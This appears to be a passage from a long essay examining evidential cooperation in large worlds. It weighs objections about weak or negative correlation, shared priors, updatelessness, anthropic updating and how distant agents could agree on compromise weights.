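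Even if Buhler is right about origins, people with much the same genes and culture often want very different things. Siblings raised together can disagree about politics, religion and the treatment of animals. A distant planet with a history like Earth's would presumably have both suffering reducers and art lovers, and Alice might correlate with both. Buhler's argument shows at most that the values of correlated agents are unrepresentative of the multiverse. They could be unrepresentative because they are typically human, and Alice would then still have partners to trade with, though a narrower range than Oesterheld has in mind.

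### The no-big-deal prior

Buhler says ECL can change what Alice does only if she is correlated with agents who have other values, can find out what those values are and how common each is, and knows which actions would serve them. He leaves open whether such agents exist and mainly questions whether she can discover their values. His objection therefore applies to the fifth premise at least as much as to the fourth.

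He proposes that everyone start by assuming they can't get this knowledge. On that assumption, Alice serves the compromise best by doing what she would have done anyway. He calls this starting point the "no-big-deal prior" and considers three arguments for abandoning it.

- The values of correlated agents might be roughly representative of the values of all superrational agents, about which Oesterheld has some evidence. Buhler rejects this because of the argument from common origins.
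- Perhaps only those correlated agents who *disagree* with Alice are representative. But an agent with other values could have come to correlate with her only by one of a few narrow routes, and Buhler sees no reason why all superrational agents would be equally likely to take them. He also knows of no method for estimating how many correlated agents disagree with her.
- Alice could try to trace every plausible route by which an agent might come to correlate with her, and predict the values at the end of each. Buhler thinks this would take simulations accurate enough to follow the effects of tiny disturbances, and doubts that the gains from trade would cover the cost. With cheaper simulations, he expects her to end up a "sucker" who makes sacrifices for nothing.

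Starting from her own goals is a reasonable prior for Alice if she has no idea what other correlated agents want. She must then spread her credence over a vast range of goals, and each will get only a small share. Her own goals are the only ones she can be confident that some correlated agents hold, because her near-copies hold them.

Staying there is harder to justify, because Alice is not wholly ignorant. She knows what values humans have, and on Buhler's own view the agents most likely to correlate with her have histories like ours. If they share our origins, their values are less typical of the multiverse but easier to guess. Buhler could answer that any agents similar enough to Alice for her to predict their values would also share her values. He would then have to show that people of her species and culture who disagree with her hardly correlate with her at all, and the three conditions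 don't mention values.

Giving up 1 for a chance of 100 can be a good choice even if it usually loses, depending on the size of the chance. So the expectation that Alice will probably be a sucker does not settle the matter either.

The no-big-deal prior is also somewhat circular under EDT. If Alice's decision to ignore ECL correlates with the decisions of many art lovers, it is evidence that they will ignore it too, and then everyone misses the gains. Without that correlation, she loses nothing by ignoring ECL. Someone who starts from the prior will therefore see no reason to leave it, while someone who starts by expecting a correlation will think that adopting it means giving up a lot.

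### Agreeing on one abstract commitment

The suffering reducer is deciding whether to promote art, and the art lover is deciding whether to help wild animals. It is hard to see how one decision could be evidence about the other. Nguyen and Aldred reply in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* that agents who differ in everything else can still face a similar abstract choice about whether to commit to benefiting the aggregate values of their partners. The suffering reducer's decision to make this commitment is evidence that the art lover makes it too. Each then works out what the commitment requires in her own surroundings.

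Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* develops the similar idea that all parties can gain from trade if they all adopt general resolutions to cooperate and keep to them. Finnveden suspects that even more abstract reasoning would extend cooperation to agents whose situations are less alike still. In the proposed algorithm, an agent tries to approximate an ideal procedure that begins by considering all the other actors who are deciding what to do. Ideally, the procedure would also tell her how much to help other value systems. Agents with different goals and options could all try to follow it.

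This is a good answer to the complaint that the practical choices have nothing in common. Two people's decisions can be correlated even when their movements differ, as when Anna and Bob bandaged different arms. It is less clear that the abstract question is the same for everyone, because some agents have much more to gain than others from saying yes.

By the same algebra as in the two-world example, an agent who gets 1 by keeping to her own cause, and would get B from a partner who cooperates, should commit herself if

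p − q > 1/B.

For the suffering reducer B is 100, so the threshold is one percentage point. If the art lover's tastes are so unusual that strangers can do little for her, and her B is only 2, she needs an influence of more than 50 percentage points. Even if the two agents agree on all the theory and use the same method to estimate their influence at, say, 10 points, only the suffering reducer will commit herself. Values therefore affect even the abstract decision, because they help to determine how much an agent stands to gain.

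Updatelessness would remove some of this difference. An updateless agent follows the plan she would have chosen before learning her own values, so she would not decline to trade merely because those values turned out to be hard to satisfy. But then only other updateless agents would be reliable partners, and being updateless is a much stricter requirement than accepting EDT.

The commenter's doubt about whether a correlation survives once an agent takes it into account applies here too. Once the suffering reducer notices that art lovers face the same abstract question, she may ask whether she could decline while they accept. Her final decision is evidence about theirs only if they also ask this and answer it as she does.

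If the suffering reducer and the art lover were both instances of one abstract algorithm, their decisions to commit would be a single decision made in two places, which might seem to close the gap. DiGiovanni thinks the claim that a person is an algorithm needs its own defence, and he does not accept that even a copy of him would be him. Supporters of the abstract commitment can do without this claim, but they then have to estimate how strong the correlation is for each kind of partner.

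An abstract commitment also gives an agent little guidance. If its wording is more general, more agents face the same choice, but each has to work out more of the details herself. If the suffering reducer and the art lover both promise to benefit the aggregate, and each then concludes that her own cause deserves most of the weight, neither will have helped the other, even though they made the same promise.

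### Could cooperating make others likelier to defect?

The correlation with other agents could also be negative, not just too weak. An agent who cooperates should then think others *less* likely to cooperate. For example, a contrarian's choices might correlate negatively with those of everyone who accepts whatever conclusion an argument supports.

Oesterheld offers a mathematical reason not to expect this in general. Let Xᵢ be 1 if agent i cooperates and 0 if she defects. The covariance of two agents' choices is the probability that both cooperate, minus the product of their separate probabilities of cooperating. It is positive when cooperation by one makes cooperation by the other more likely, and negative when it makes it less likely. To convert it into acausal influence, one divides by the variance of the first agent's choice, which is x(1 − x) if she cooperates with probability x:

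p − q = Cov(X₁, X₂) / [x(1 − x)].

In Alice's earlier table, for example, she and Bob each cooperate with probability 0.5, and the probability that they both cooperate together is 0.4. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 and the variance is 0.25, so the influence is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6, or 60 percentage points, as before.

The bound comes from the total number of cooperators. A variance can never be negative, so

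0 ≤ Var(X₁ + … + Xₙ) = Σ Var(Xᵢ) + Σ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ),

where the last sum runs over all n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different agents. The variance of a yes-or-no choice is at most 1/4, so the n variances add up to at most n/4. The covariances must therefore add up to at least −n/4. Dividing by the number of pairs gives

average covariance ≥ −1/(4(n − 1)).

It can't exceed 1/4 either, because the covariance of two choices is at most the product of their standard deviations, each of which is at most 1/2.

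With two agents, the covariance can range from −1/4 to 1/4, and the agents could always do the opposite of each other. With three, the lower limit on the average covariance rises to −1/8 because at least one pair must agree. If Bea always does the opposite of Ann, and Cal the opposite of Bea, then Cal does the same as Ann. Three agents cannot reach −1/8, because that would require exactly one and a half of them to cooperate every time. The lowest average they can reach is −1/9, for instance when exactly one of the three cooperates and each is equally likely to be the one. No two cooperate at once, so the covariance of each pair is 0 − (1/3 × 1/3) = −1/9.

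In that case, Ann knows that if she cooperates, neither of the others does, and if she defects, each of them has an even chance of being the cooperator. Her influence over each is −50 percentage points, so if she cooperates, she should expect one fewer cooperator among the other two than if she defects. The same limit applies to any number of agents who are all equally likely to cooperate. With n agents, their average influence over one another is at least −1/(n − 1). Each has n − 1 others to influence, so an average agent who cooperates should expect at most one fewer cooperator among the others, and could expect as many as n − 1 more. For a billion agents, the range runs from one fewer cooperator to almost a billion more.

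The bound holds for any one person's coherent beliefs about the whole group, but not for the average of different people's beliefs about their own influence, since every one of them could think of herself as the exception.

An average is also weak evidence about any particular agent. Suppose 999 of 1,000 agents always make the same choice as one another, cooperating or defecting with equal probability, and the remaining agent always does the opposite. The average covariance is about 0.249, almost the maximum, yet the contrarian's influence over every other agent is −100 points, because they all defect if she cooperates and cooperate if she defects. Someone with no information about herself could reasonably expect to be among the 999, but the suffering reducer knows her own values.

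Those values could be exactly what divides the population. Suppose half of all agents are suffering reducers and half are art lovers. Everyone in a camp makes the same choice, with an even chance of switching or staying, and the two camps always choose differently. If there are m agents in each camp, there are m(m − 1) pairs within the camps, each with a covariance of 1/4, and m² pairs across them, each with a covariance of −1/4. The average is

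(1/4) × [m(m − 1) − m²] / [m(2m − 1)] = −1/(4(2m − 1)).

Since n is 2m, this is exactly Oesterheld's lower limit. With a billion agents it is practically zero, but it isn't harmless. Whenever the suffering reducer switches, every other suffering reducer switches too and every art lover stays put, so her side makes all the sacrifices and she receives nothing.

Such a division could arise without spite or contrariness, even between agents who reason identically. Suppose everyone accepts the rule "work for whichever goal is most common in the multiverse" and, from the same considerations, agrees on which goal that is. If it is art, suffering reducers switch and art lovers carry on as before, and if it is less suffering, the reverse happens. One camp's switching is then perfect evidence that the other will stay. Under the rule "help whichever cause your resources can help most", both camps would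 switch in the two-world example, and the correlation would be positive. The suffering reducer therefore needs to know both how closely the art lovers resemble her and which rule they share with her.

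## How far the conclusion depends on prior beliefs

Oesterheld argued that weak correlation can still have a large effect, because raising the chance of cooperation by one percentage point for each of a billion agents means ten million more cooperators. But some of those cooperators are suffering reducers who give up relief work, so even ten million may not help the cause of reducing suffering.

### Why the number of agents cancels out

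Treutlein's model, in which each player is a whole civilisation of some type, makes the comparison exact. If everyone follows a plan α, a player can expect a payoff of

EU(α) = u₀(α) + (n − 1) × Σ w(t) × u(t, α).

n is the number of players, and u₀(α) is what the player achieves for its own goals at home. The weight w(t) is the probability the player gives to any other player being of type t, and u(t, α) is what one player of type t contributes to those goals. The sum runs over every type, including the player's own.

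The formula assumes that contributions from different regions add up. That suits someone who wants to minimise total suffering, but not someone who cares about average happiness across the multiverse. The formula also assumes that only a civilisation's type matters, not its location.

In a small world, the player's own contribution is a large part of the total. With three players and two equally common types, a suffering reducer expects one of the other two players to share her values, so on average there are two suffering reducers and one art lover. With 1,001 players she expects 501 and 500, and her own contribution hardly matters. The factor n − 1 then multiplies the payoff of every plan alike, so it drops out of any comparison between them. If α is the compromise and β is the default, in which everyone keeps to their own cause, the compromise is better for her when

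Σ w(t) × [u(t, α) − u(t, β)] > 0.

Each bracket is the compromise payoff minus the default payoff. It is negative for her own type, whose members give up some of their work for her cause, and positive for any type that helps her more under the compromise. Making the world a million times larger, with the same mix of types, does not change the answer. The weights, which are beliefs about civilisations that nobody will observe, determine the answer.

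Treutlein notes that the simplification may fail if there are about as many types as players. If nearly every civilisation had different values, the suffering reducer might expect only a few others to share hers, however large the world. Her own sacrifice would then matter as much as it does in a small world.

The model also assumes that the players know how many of them there are. If they don't, n cancels only within each hypothesis about the size of the world. Suppose the suffering reducer thinks a thousand civilisations and a billion are equally likely, and expects the compromise to help her cause in the smaller world but harm it in the larger one. If the gains and losses per civilisation are similar, a million times as much is at stake in the larger world, so she should act almost as if she were certain she lived there. Large numbers therefore do affect her decision, but they can favour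 rejecting the compromise as easily as accepting it.

### How weak a correlation is too weak

The weights in the formula can also reflect how strongly the suffering reducer's choice correlates with other agents' choices. Let c_o be her influence over an agent with other values and c_s her influence over an agent who shares her own, and let N_o and N_s be the numbers of such agents. If each suffering reducer who switches costs her cause one unit and each art lover who switches brings it g units, switching pays when

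c_o × N_o × g > c_s × N_s.

Suppose there are ten art lovers for every suffering reducer and g is 20. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the literature. Switching is then worthwhile if c_o/c_s is greater than 1/200.

| Influence over art lovers relative to influence over suffering reducers | Units gained per unit given up |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 20 |
| 1/100 | 2 |
| 1/200 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.2 |

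Someone who thinks the ratio is a tenth will think switching is well worth it, while someone who thinks it is a thousandth will expect to get back only a fifth of what she gives up. Nobody has measured the ratio, and the arguments about whether correlation follows values do not narrow it to within a factor of a hundred.

Doubt about how many agents reason as the suffering reducer does need not weaken the case for compromise. Suppose only one agent in ten thousand does, and the rest choose independently of her. If the proportion is the same among art lovers and suffering reducers, the gains and losses from compromise shrink together. The compromise looks worse only if she thinks art lovers are less likely than other suffering reducers to reason as she does. That has the same effect on her decision as believing that art lovers are rarer, so Treutlein's model needs no separate term for doubts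 about similarity.

She may also be unsure of the ratio, and it then matters which of the two influences she is unsure about. Suppose she is certain that other suffering reducers will match her choice, so c_s is 1, and thinks c_o is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.001. For each unit she gives up, she expects to gain 10.1 units, the average of 20 and 0.2, so she should switch. She should switch even if she thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that c_o is 0.1.

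Suppose instead that she is certain that c_o is 0.001 and thinks c_s is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1. The possible ratios are still a tenth and a thousandth. But for each suffering reducer in the world, switching has an expected gain of 10 × 20 × 0.001 = 0.2 units and an expected loss of 0.505, so she should keep to her cause. Two people can therefore agree on the odds of every ratio and still disagree about whether to cooperate.

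The first description seems more natural for near-copies, whose influence on one another is clearly close to 1. But most agents who share the suffering reducer's values are not near-copies, and her influence over them is almost as uncertain as her influence over art lovers.

### The double decrease

So far each agent has had to switch completely or not at all. If agents can divide their resources between causes, a weak correlation leads them to trade less and lowers the expected return on each unit they give. Treutlein calls this the "double decrease" and credits Stuart Armstrong, who described it in 2017.

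For example, suppose two agents can help each other, and each unit of help is worth 1 to the recipient. The sacrifice per unit rises steadily from zero, reaching x once an agent has given x units. Each thinks there is a probability w that the other exists, and they divide the gains equally. Each should then give help until the next unit requires a sacrifice of w, because that is the expected value of the matching unit she gets back. She gives w units at a total sacrifice of w²/2 and expects w × w in return, for a net gain of w²/2. If w falls from 1 to 0.5, her net gain falls from 0.5 to 0.125.

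Treutlein works through a similar case with two types of player, each with one unit of resources. The good that a player does for a cause is the square root of what it spends on it. Let w now be the probability that another player has the other type's values. If every player spends a share s on the other type's cause, each can expect

(1 − w)√(1 − s) + w√s

from a typical other player. The best share is w²/[(1 − w)² + w²], and the gain over keeping everything for one's own cause is

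√((1 − w)² + w²)/(1 − w) − 1.

When w is a half, each player gives away half its resources and gains 41 per cent. When w is a tenth, each player gives away about 1 per cent and gains 0.6 per cent.

The decline is slower if returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources does the same amount of extra good. The first resources spent on a neglected cause then achieve a great deal, and the best share to give away is w. Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which trading at all matters far more to the parties than getting a larger share of the gains. The table applies the formulas for both cases, and its last two columns give the gains for players with 100 units of resources and with a billion.

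| Belief in the other type (w) | Share given, square-root returns | Gain, square-root returns | Share given, logarithmic returns | Gain with 100 units | Gain with a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

The earlier illustration fits this framework if w/(1 − w) is the ratio of c_o × N_o to c_s × N_s. With an influence ratio of a tenth and ten art lovers per suffering reducer, the two types have equal weight and the gain is 41 per cent under square-root returns. If the influence ratio is instead a thousandth, the gain falls to about 0.005 per cent. Even with logarithmic returns and a billion units, it is only about 0.7 per cent.

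These gains are never negative, because players who doubt the correlation give away very little. But players can still lose by overestimating the correlation. If w is really a tenth but everyone believes it is a half, they all give away half their resources, and under square-root returns each ends up about 21 per cent worse off than if nobody had traded.

### Whether the argument is a Pascal's mugging

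An argument that multiplies a weak influence by a vast number of agents may seem like a case of what Eliezer Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging". In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal does not believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until he promises a thousand quadrillion happy days of life. Because Pascal maximises expected value, and the reward has grown faster than his confidence in it has shrunk, he hands over the wallet.

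Oesterheld replies that Pascal will almost certainly get nothing, while someone with a small influence over each of very many agents will almost certainly have some effect. He compares the second case to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. Any particular ball is probably not blue, but the box will almost certainly contain between 900 and 1,100 blue balls. The chance that it contains none is less than one in 10⁴³⁴.

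The reply depends on the draws being independent. Suppose instead that the box came from a factory that fills one box in a thousand entirely with blue balls and puts none in the rest. Each ball still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, and the expected number is still a thousand, but there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the box contains no blue balls.

An influence of one percentage point over each of a billion agents is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that each agent separately has a 1 per cent chance of following the same reasoning as the suffering reducer. It could also mean that she gives a 1 per cent chance to a theory on which all of them match her choice, and a 99 per cent chance to one on which her choice is no evidence about any of them. The expected number of extra cooperators is ten million in both cases, but in the second there are probably none.

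Some of her doubts are of the first kind, such as whether a given art lover has heard of the argument or was in the mood to accept it. Her more serious doubts are of the second kind, and adding more agents does not reduce them. If minds with different values hardly correlate, that is as true of a billion art lovers as of one, and if EDT is mistaken, it is mistaken about all of them. Supporters of ECL accept that the charge could hold if either all the influences were real or none were, but they think this is likely only for someone very confident in CDT.

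Doubting the theory behind acausal trade does not by itself make the argument a Pascal's mugging, in which someone is persuaded to act on a tiny chance of a huge payoff. People often reasonably act on a 10 per cent chance. About a fifth of the decision theorists in the 2020 survey favoured one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, as evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends, so a tiny credence in EDT would be hard to justify. It is easier to defend a tiny credence that agents with different values make strongly correlated decisions.

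Within EDT, a larger population also doesn't have the effect of the mugger's larger promises, because it increases costs and benefits in proportion. A larger benefit per unit of cost, g, does have that effect. Suppose the suffering reducer thinks that c_o/c_s is either a tenth or zero, with ten art lovers for every suffering reducer as before. She should switch if she gives the first possibility a probability above 1/g, which is 5 per cent if g is 20 and one in a million if g is a million. If g is a million, she would be giving up real relief work because of a theory she is almost sure is false. If that seems wrong to her, she is objecting to maximising expected value in general, and this gives her no reason to object when g is 20.

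### Whether the agents share a prior

The suffering reducer's estimates must also fit the art lovers' beliefs, since the art lovers will cooperate only if they too expect to benefit from the trade. Treutlein ensures this by assuming a common prior, a single probability distribution over types that every player accepts and knows the others accept. The players' beliefs then differ only because each learns its own type.

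Even that can produce a large disagreement. Suppose everyone starts out unsure between two universes with the same number of civilisations. In the first, 90 of every 100 civilisations are suffering reducers and 10 are art lovers, and in the second the proportions are reversed. A civilisation that finds itself to be a suffering reducer has evidence for the first universe, where such civilisations are nine times as common. It raises its probability for that universe from 50 to 90 per cent, and so expects

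0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82

suffering reducers and 18 art lovers in every hundred civilisations. An art lover expects the opposite. Neither has made a mistake, yet each thinks the other's type is fairly rare. If influence is the same over both types, the suffering reducer should switch only if g is more than 82/18, or about 4.6. When resources are divisible and returns follow the square root, the gain from trade is only 2.4 per cent.

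Disagreement about how common each type is reduces the gains from compromise more than rarity does. In another of Treutlein's examples, both types agree that three-quarters of all players belong to the first type and a quarter to the second. Compromise raises the first type's payoff from 0.75 to 0.92 and the second's from 0.25 to 0.39, so even the common type gains more than a fifth. When each type instead believes that the other makes up only a quarter of players, the gain is 5.4 per cent.

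Without a common prior, the art lovers' beliefs could differ from the suffering reducer's in ways that no shared evidence explains. The art lovers might have started with a different view of how evolution shapes minds, or of which hypotheses count as simple. Treutlein says that dropping the assumption could reduce the gains from trade further or "completely break the analysis". Civilisations that never meet can't bring their views closer through argument and shared experience, as people can, but those that study similar physics and biology may still come to agree on a good deal.

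The suffering reducer does not need every art lover to share her prior. As with other doubts about similarity, people who reject it do no harm if they are equally common among suffering reducers and art lovers. She has more reason to worry if people's priors correlate with their values, for example if art lovers are generally more sceptical about minds unlike their own.

### Planning before one knows one's values

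Much of this disagreement arises because agents update on who they are, so one proposed remedy is updatelessness. Oesterheld explains it with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000 only if it predicts you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

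Paying now simply costs $100. But before the toss, a plan to pay was worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

An agent who could commit in advance to paying would therefore do so. An updateless agent pays even without a commitment, because she still judges the plan by the probabilities she had before the toss. An ordinary follower of EDT who has made no commitment keeps her $100.

Learning one's own values can be like seeing how the coin landed. Suppose a compromise would give every suffering reducer 100 units and take one from every art lover. An art lover who knows her values has no reason to join. An agent who did not yet know her values, and thought she was equally likely to be either, would expect to gain 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1 = 49.5 units. If art lovers are updateless about their values, they will cooperate and bear the loss, giving suffering reducers partners they would otherwise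 lack.

One weakness of the comparison is that you existed before Omega tossed the coin and could have promised to pay, whereas an art lover never existed without her values. By the time she can make any agreement, she already knows that she would lose by this one. Oesterheld's case for updatelessness is based on how an agent would commit to respond to future information, so it does not clearly cover values she has had from the start.

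An updateless agent must also decide how much of her knowledge to set aside. Suppose Omega makes its request depend on whether 17 × 19 is 323, instead of on a coin toss. She may briefly be unsure of the answer, but it would be odd for her to treat that uncertainty as a fair lottery and pay after doing the calculation. If she should ignore the result of the coin toss but not that of the calculation, some principle has to separate the two. Two updateless agents who set aside different knowledge will start from different priors and may choose different plans, so updatelessness does not remove the need for a common prior.

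### Whether evidential reasoners count the same agents twice

A follower of EDT who keeps her own values must still decide what to infer from having them. This is a question in anthropics, the study of what observers should conclude from their own existence and observations. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) compares three rules. The self-indication assumption favours a world in proportion to how many of its observers have one's evidence. The self-sampling assumption, applied to all observers, favours a world in proportion to the *fraction* of its observers who have that evidence. A minimal version of the self-sampling assumption rules out only worlds where nobody has the evidence.

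In the two-universe example, the first two rules both lead the suffering reducer to 90 per cent, because the universes have equally many civilisations. Under the minimal rule she stays at 50 per cent, because both universes contain suffering reducers. Critics argue that combining either of the first two rules with EDT counts the same evidence twice, though both may seem obviously better than the minimal rule.

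In an example from Paul Christiano that DiGiovanni discusses, a calculator is right 99 per cent of the time. You think a mathematical statement has an even chance of being true, and the calculator displays "true". Someone offers you a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true and costs you $1,000 if it is false. You now think the statement is 99 per cent likely to be true, so the bet's expected value for you alone is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000, a loss of about $9.

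Now suppose that N copies of you across a large universe are using similar calculators, and that you care about their total winnings. Everyone who sees "true" will bet if you do. If the statement is true, that is 99 per cent of the copies, and if it is false, only 1 per cent. EDT with updating then values the bet at

0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ $0.88N,

and you accept. The display has affected the calculation twice, first by raising the probability that the statement is true and then by making the winners more numerous than the losers. Christiano thinks 99 per cent is clearly the right figure to bet on. His solution is to give EDT the original probability of a half and let the number of copies do the work of updating. The bet is then worth about −$4.50 for each copy, and you refuse it.

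Critics also argue that EDT with updating can lead to a guaranteed loss. DiGiovanni uses an example from the philosopher Rachael Briggs, with the figures rounded here. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $17 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $14 if it lands tails. She then goes to sleep. She wakes on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday with no memory of the first waking. Each time she wakes, she can take another bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

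The first bet is worth $1.50 on average, so she takes it. When she wakes, the self-indication assumption gives tails a probability of two-thirds, because tails means two wakings. Under EDT, she also assumes that if she bets now, she bets at the other waking too, so tails would bring her $12. The second bet therefore seems to be worth (2/3) × $12 − (1/3) × $19, or about $1.67, and she takes that too. She ends up $2 poorer however the coin landed, because she wins $17 and loses $19 on heads, and loses $14 and wins $12 on tails.

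If Beauty keeps her probability of tails at a half, she values the second bet at −$3.50 and turns it down. Some philosophers concluded that "halfers", who keep that probability, can avoid such traps by following EDT. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) constructs a variant with a Dutch book (a set of bets that together guarantee a loss) against followers of EDT, whether they are halfers or "thirders", who lower the probability of heads to a third. His argument requires Beauty's choice to be evidence about what she does at wakings where her information is different but "symmetric". ECL requires something very similar, since the suffering reducer and the art lover never have exactly the same information. Supporters of ECL therefore cannot easily answer Conitzer by denying that choices correlate in such cases.

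DiGiovanni defends updating against both objections. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she should accept only the first bet given her beliefs that day, so she avoids a guaranteed loss. If she cannot, she has to decide using the beliefs she has on waking, and given those, the second bet is good whatever she did on Sunday. On double counting, he argues that the probability that a world is actual and the number of agents in it whose choices match one's own are separate facts, and he sees no principled reason to ignore either. He also finds it strange to let beliefs about the world depend on one's decision theory or altruism. The calculator problem arises only for someone who follows EDT and cares about the copies' winnings, yet a selfish causalist has the same evidence about the statement.

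This defence is convincing about belief but less so about action. Someone who could commit herself before the coin toss would avoid the policy she will follow if she cannot commit, and an updateless agent regards that as a defect in the policy. DiGiovanni replies that after the toss, the world in which the coin landed the other way does not exist. He admits he cannot show that someone who takes the earlier standpoint as basic is wrong.

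The choice of rule makes a large difference for the suffering reducer. If she does not update on her own values, she treats the two universes as equally likely and expects 50 suffering reducers and 50 art lovers in every hundred civilisations. With equal influence over both types, switching is worthwhile whenever g is more than 1, instead of 4.6. If art lovers reason the same way, the gain under square-root returns is 41 per cent instead of 2.4.

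The rules also differ in how they treat the size of the world. EDT already gives a world with a billion civilisations a million times the weight of a world with a thousand, because so many more choices are at stake. If agents in the suffering reducer's position are equally common in both worlds, the self-indication assumption also makes the larger world a million times more probable relative to the smaller one, so its total weight is a trillion times greater. She will then act on the balance of types in the larger world, even if she began by thinking such a world very unlikely.

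## Agreeing on terms with partners who cannot be consulted

So far, the suffering reducer has known that her partners love art, because Oesterheld stipulated it. Someone who acted on the argument in practice would have to work out what distant agents want, how much of it to provide and what to expect in return, without asking them.

### What distant agents want

Oesterheld uses as evidence the values of people on Earth, especially those who take superrationality seriously, and what scientists know about how values arise through biological evolution and then through culture. He would combine the two by asking, for values that humans hold, whether evolution tends to produce them or whether they are accidents of our history.

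Distant cooperators can serve an agent's values only if those values concern outcomes as well as her own conduct, and extend to places she will never see. Hardly anyone has studied what humans want for alien civilisations, so Oesterheld turns to research on attitudes to the distant future. Bain and colleagues (2013) asked people to imagine society in 2050 if, for example, marijuana had become legal or many more people were atheists. Participants supported a change today if they believed it would make future people more caring and moral. Their expectations about crime, poverty or economic development had much less effect.

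If many distant agents share the participants' preference for kindness over happiness, someone who tried to please them by maximising happiness would be pursuing the wrong goal. But the participants may have valued kindness because they expected it to make people happier. People also disagree about what counts as moral, as a devout Jain and a devout Salafist would. Oesterheld treats the finding as an illustration and does not recommend acting on it.

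Evolutionary reasoning supports some broader guesses about what these partners value. Natural selection can favour reciprocity, so Oesterheld is reasonably confident that many evolved creatures care about the preferences of others who can return a favour. Few will care about the Bible or the United States. Even on Earth, such attachments often have about as many opponents as supporters, so they may cancel out in a compromise.

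Culture also affects who accepts superrationality. In surveys of LessWrong's members, about ten times as many people favoured one-boxing in Newcomb's problem as two-boxing. The members were overwhelmingly liberal and cared more about animals than most people in Western industrialised countries. Oesterheld compares this tiny, peculiar sample to the computer users of 1970, who had little in common with the people who use computers now. Among philosophers, the strongest correlation he reports between one-boxing and any other view is only about 0.15. Many distant cooperators may be artificial intelligences or brains copied into a computer, rather than evolved creatures.

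Many people have told Oesterheld privately that this evidence is too weak to act on, and that we should therefore serve only our own values. He replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. Someone from a planet where everyone shared the same values would have little reason to give weight to any other particular set. But on Earth every set of values has rivals that are about as common, so nobody can assume that their own is more common elsewhere. He adds that we can cooperate without detailed knowledge of others' values, for instance by leaving decisions to better-informed successors, or by favouring concerns that are probably widespread, such as welfare and justice, over loyalty to a particular nation.

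This is a good reply about how common various values are, but the suffering reducer also needs to know what those values consist of. Suppose a unit of her resources does 1 unit of good for her own cause. A unit spent on art does 3 units of good for art lovers if she picks a kind they value, and none if she doesn't. If she has a one-in-four chance of picking correctly, the expected good is only 0.75 units. Even under a compromise that weighted both causes equally, she should then spend her resources on her own. Oesterheld accepts that a set of values can carry a high weight and still have little effect on decisions if nobody is sure what it contains.

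How much a wrong guess matters depends on how values are distributed among distant agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile. A mind that shared all of them except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with endless repetitions of one ideal experience. If distant agents' values form small, separate clusters, acting on a slightly wrong guess benefits nobody. If their values fill a continuous region, it benefits someone other than the intended partner, which is just as good for the compromise. Oesterheld thinks a large enough multiverse would contain many of the combinations of values that are missing on Earth. For example, there may be believers whose Bible commands them to fast during Ramadan.

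CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* proposes counting only values found on Earth, which avoids most of the guesswork about alien minds. If we cooperate only with values we know, distant civilisations that reason the same way will do the same. Including more values would not clearly be better, because every cooperator would have to divide their attention among more of them. Under this plan, the suffering reducer can expect help only from civilisations that already know of values like hers.

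### Three players and six cakes

Knowing what everyone wants does not settle how much each should get. Oesterheld illustrates this with three players whose reasoning is strongly correlated. They know one another's tastes but cannot communicate, and each can send one box of cake to each of the others.

| | Owns | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 | 2 |
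| Player 2 | 3 vanilla | 4 | 1 |
| Player 3 | 1 strawberry | 1 | 1 |

If they all keep their own cake, their payoffs are 3, 3 and 1. They would all do better if Player 1 had one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, Player 2 had one strawberry and Player 3 had two vanilla, which would give them 5, 4 and 2. But infinitely many other divisions would also leave everyone better off. In the donation game, cooperating meant sending the letter C. Here it could mean any of these divisions, so Player 1 can be certain that Player 2 reasons as he does and still not know how much vanilla to expect if he gives up his strawberry cake.

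Oesterheld's answer is the compromise utility function. He relies on a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. If the compromise ranks one option at least as high as another whenever every player likes it at least as much, the theorem implies that the compromise is a weighted sum of the players' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and even allows a player to put all the weight on his own utility.

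Treutlein proves that the players miss potential gains if they use different weights, at least when contributions from different regions add up and resources can shift smoothly between goals. Suppose that giving up one unit of suffering relief yields two more units of art in one region and three in another. If the first region produced one more unit of relief and two fewer of art, while the second produced one fewer unit of relief and three more of art, total relief would stay the same and there would be one more unit of art. Such improvements remain possible until both regions trade off relief against art at the same rate, which happens when everyone maximises the same weighted sum.

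Agents who each favour their own values can both lose out. For example, two agents might each be able to produce 10 units for herself or 15 for the other. If each gives her own goals double weight, both will pursue their own goals and get 10 units instead of 15.

### Choosing the weights

Utility has no natural unit, so giving everyone equal weight, which seems fair, produces a result that depends on how each player's values are scaled. Multiplying all of Player 3's values by 100 would not change any choice he makes, but equal weights would then give him all six cakes. With the values in the table, equal weights give Player 2 all the strawberry cakes and Player 1 all the vanilla ones. Each of them gets a utility of 8, and Player 3 loses the one cake he had.

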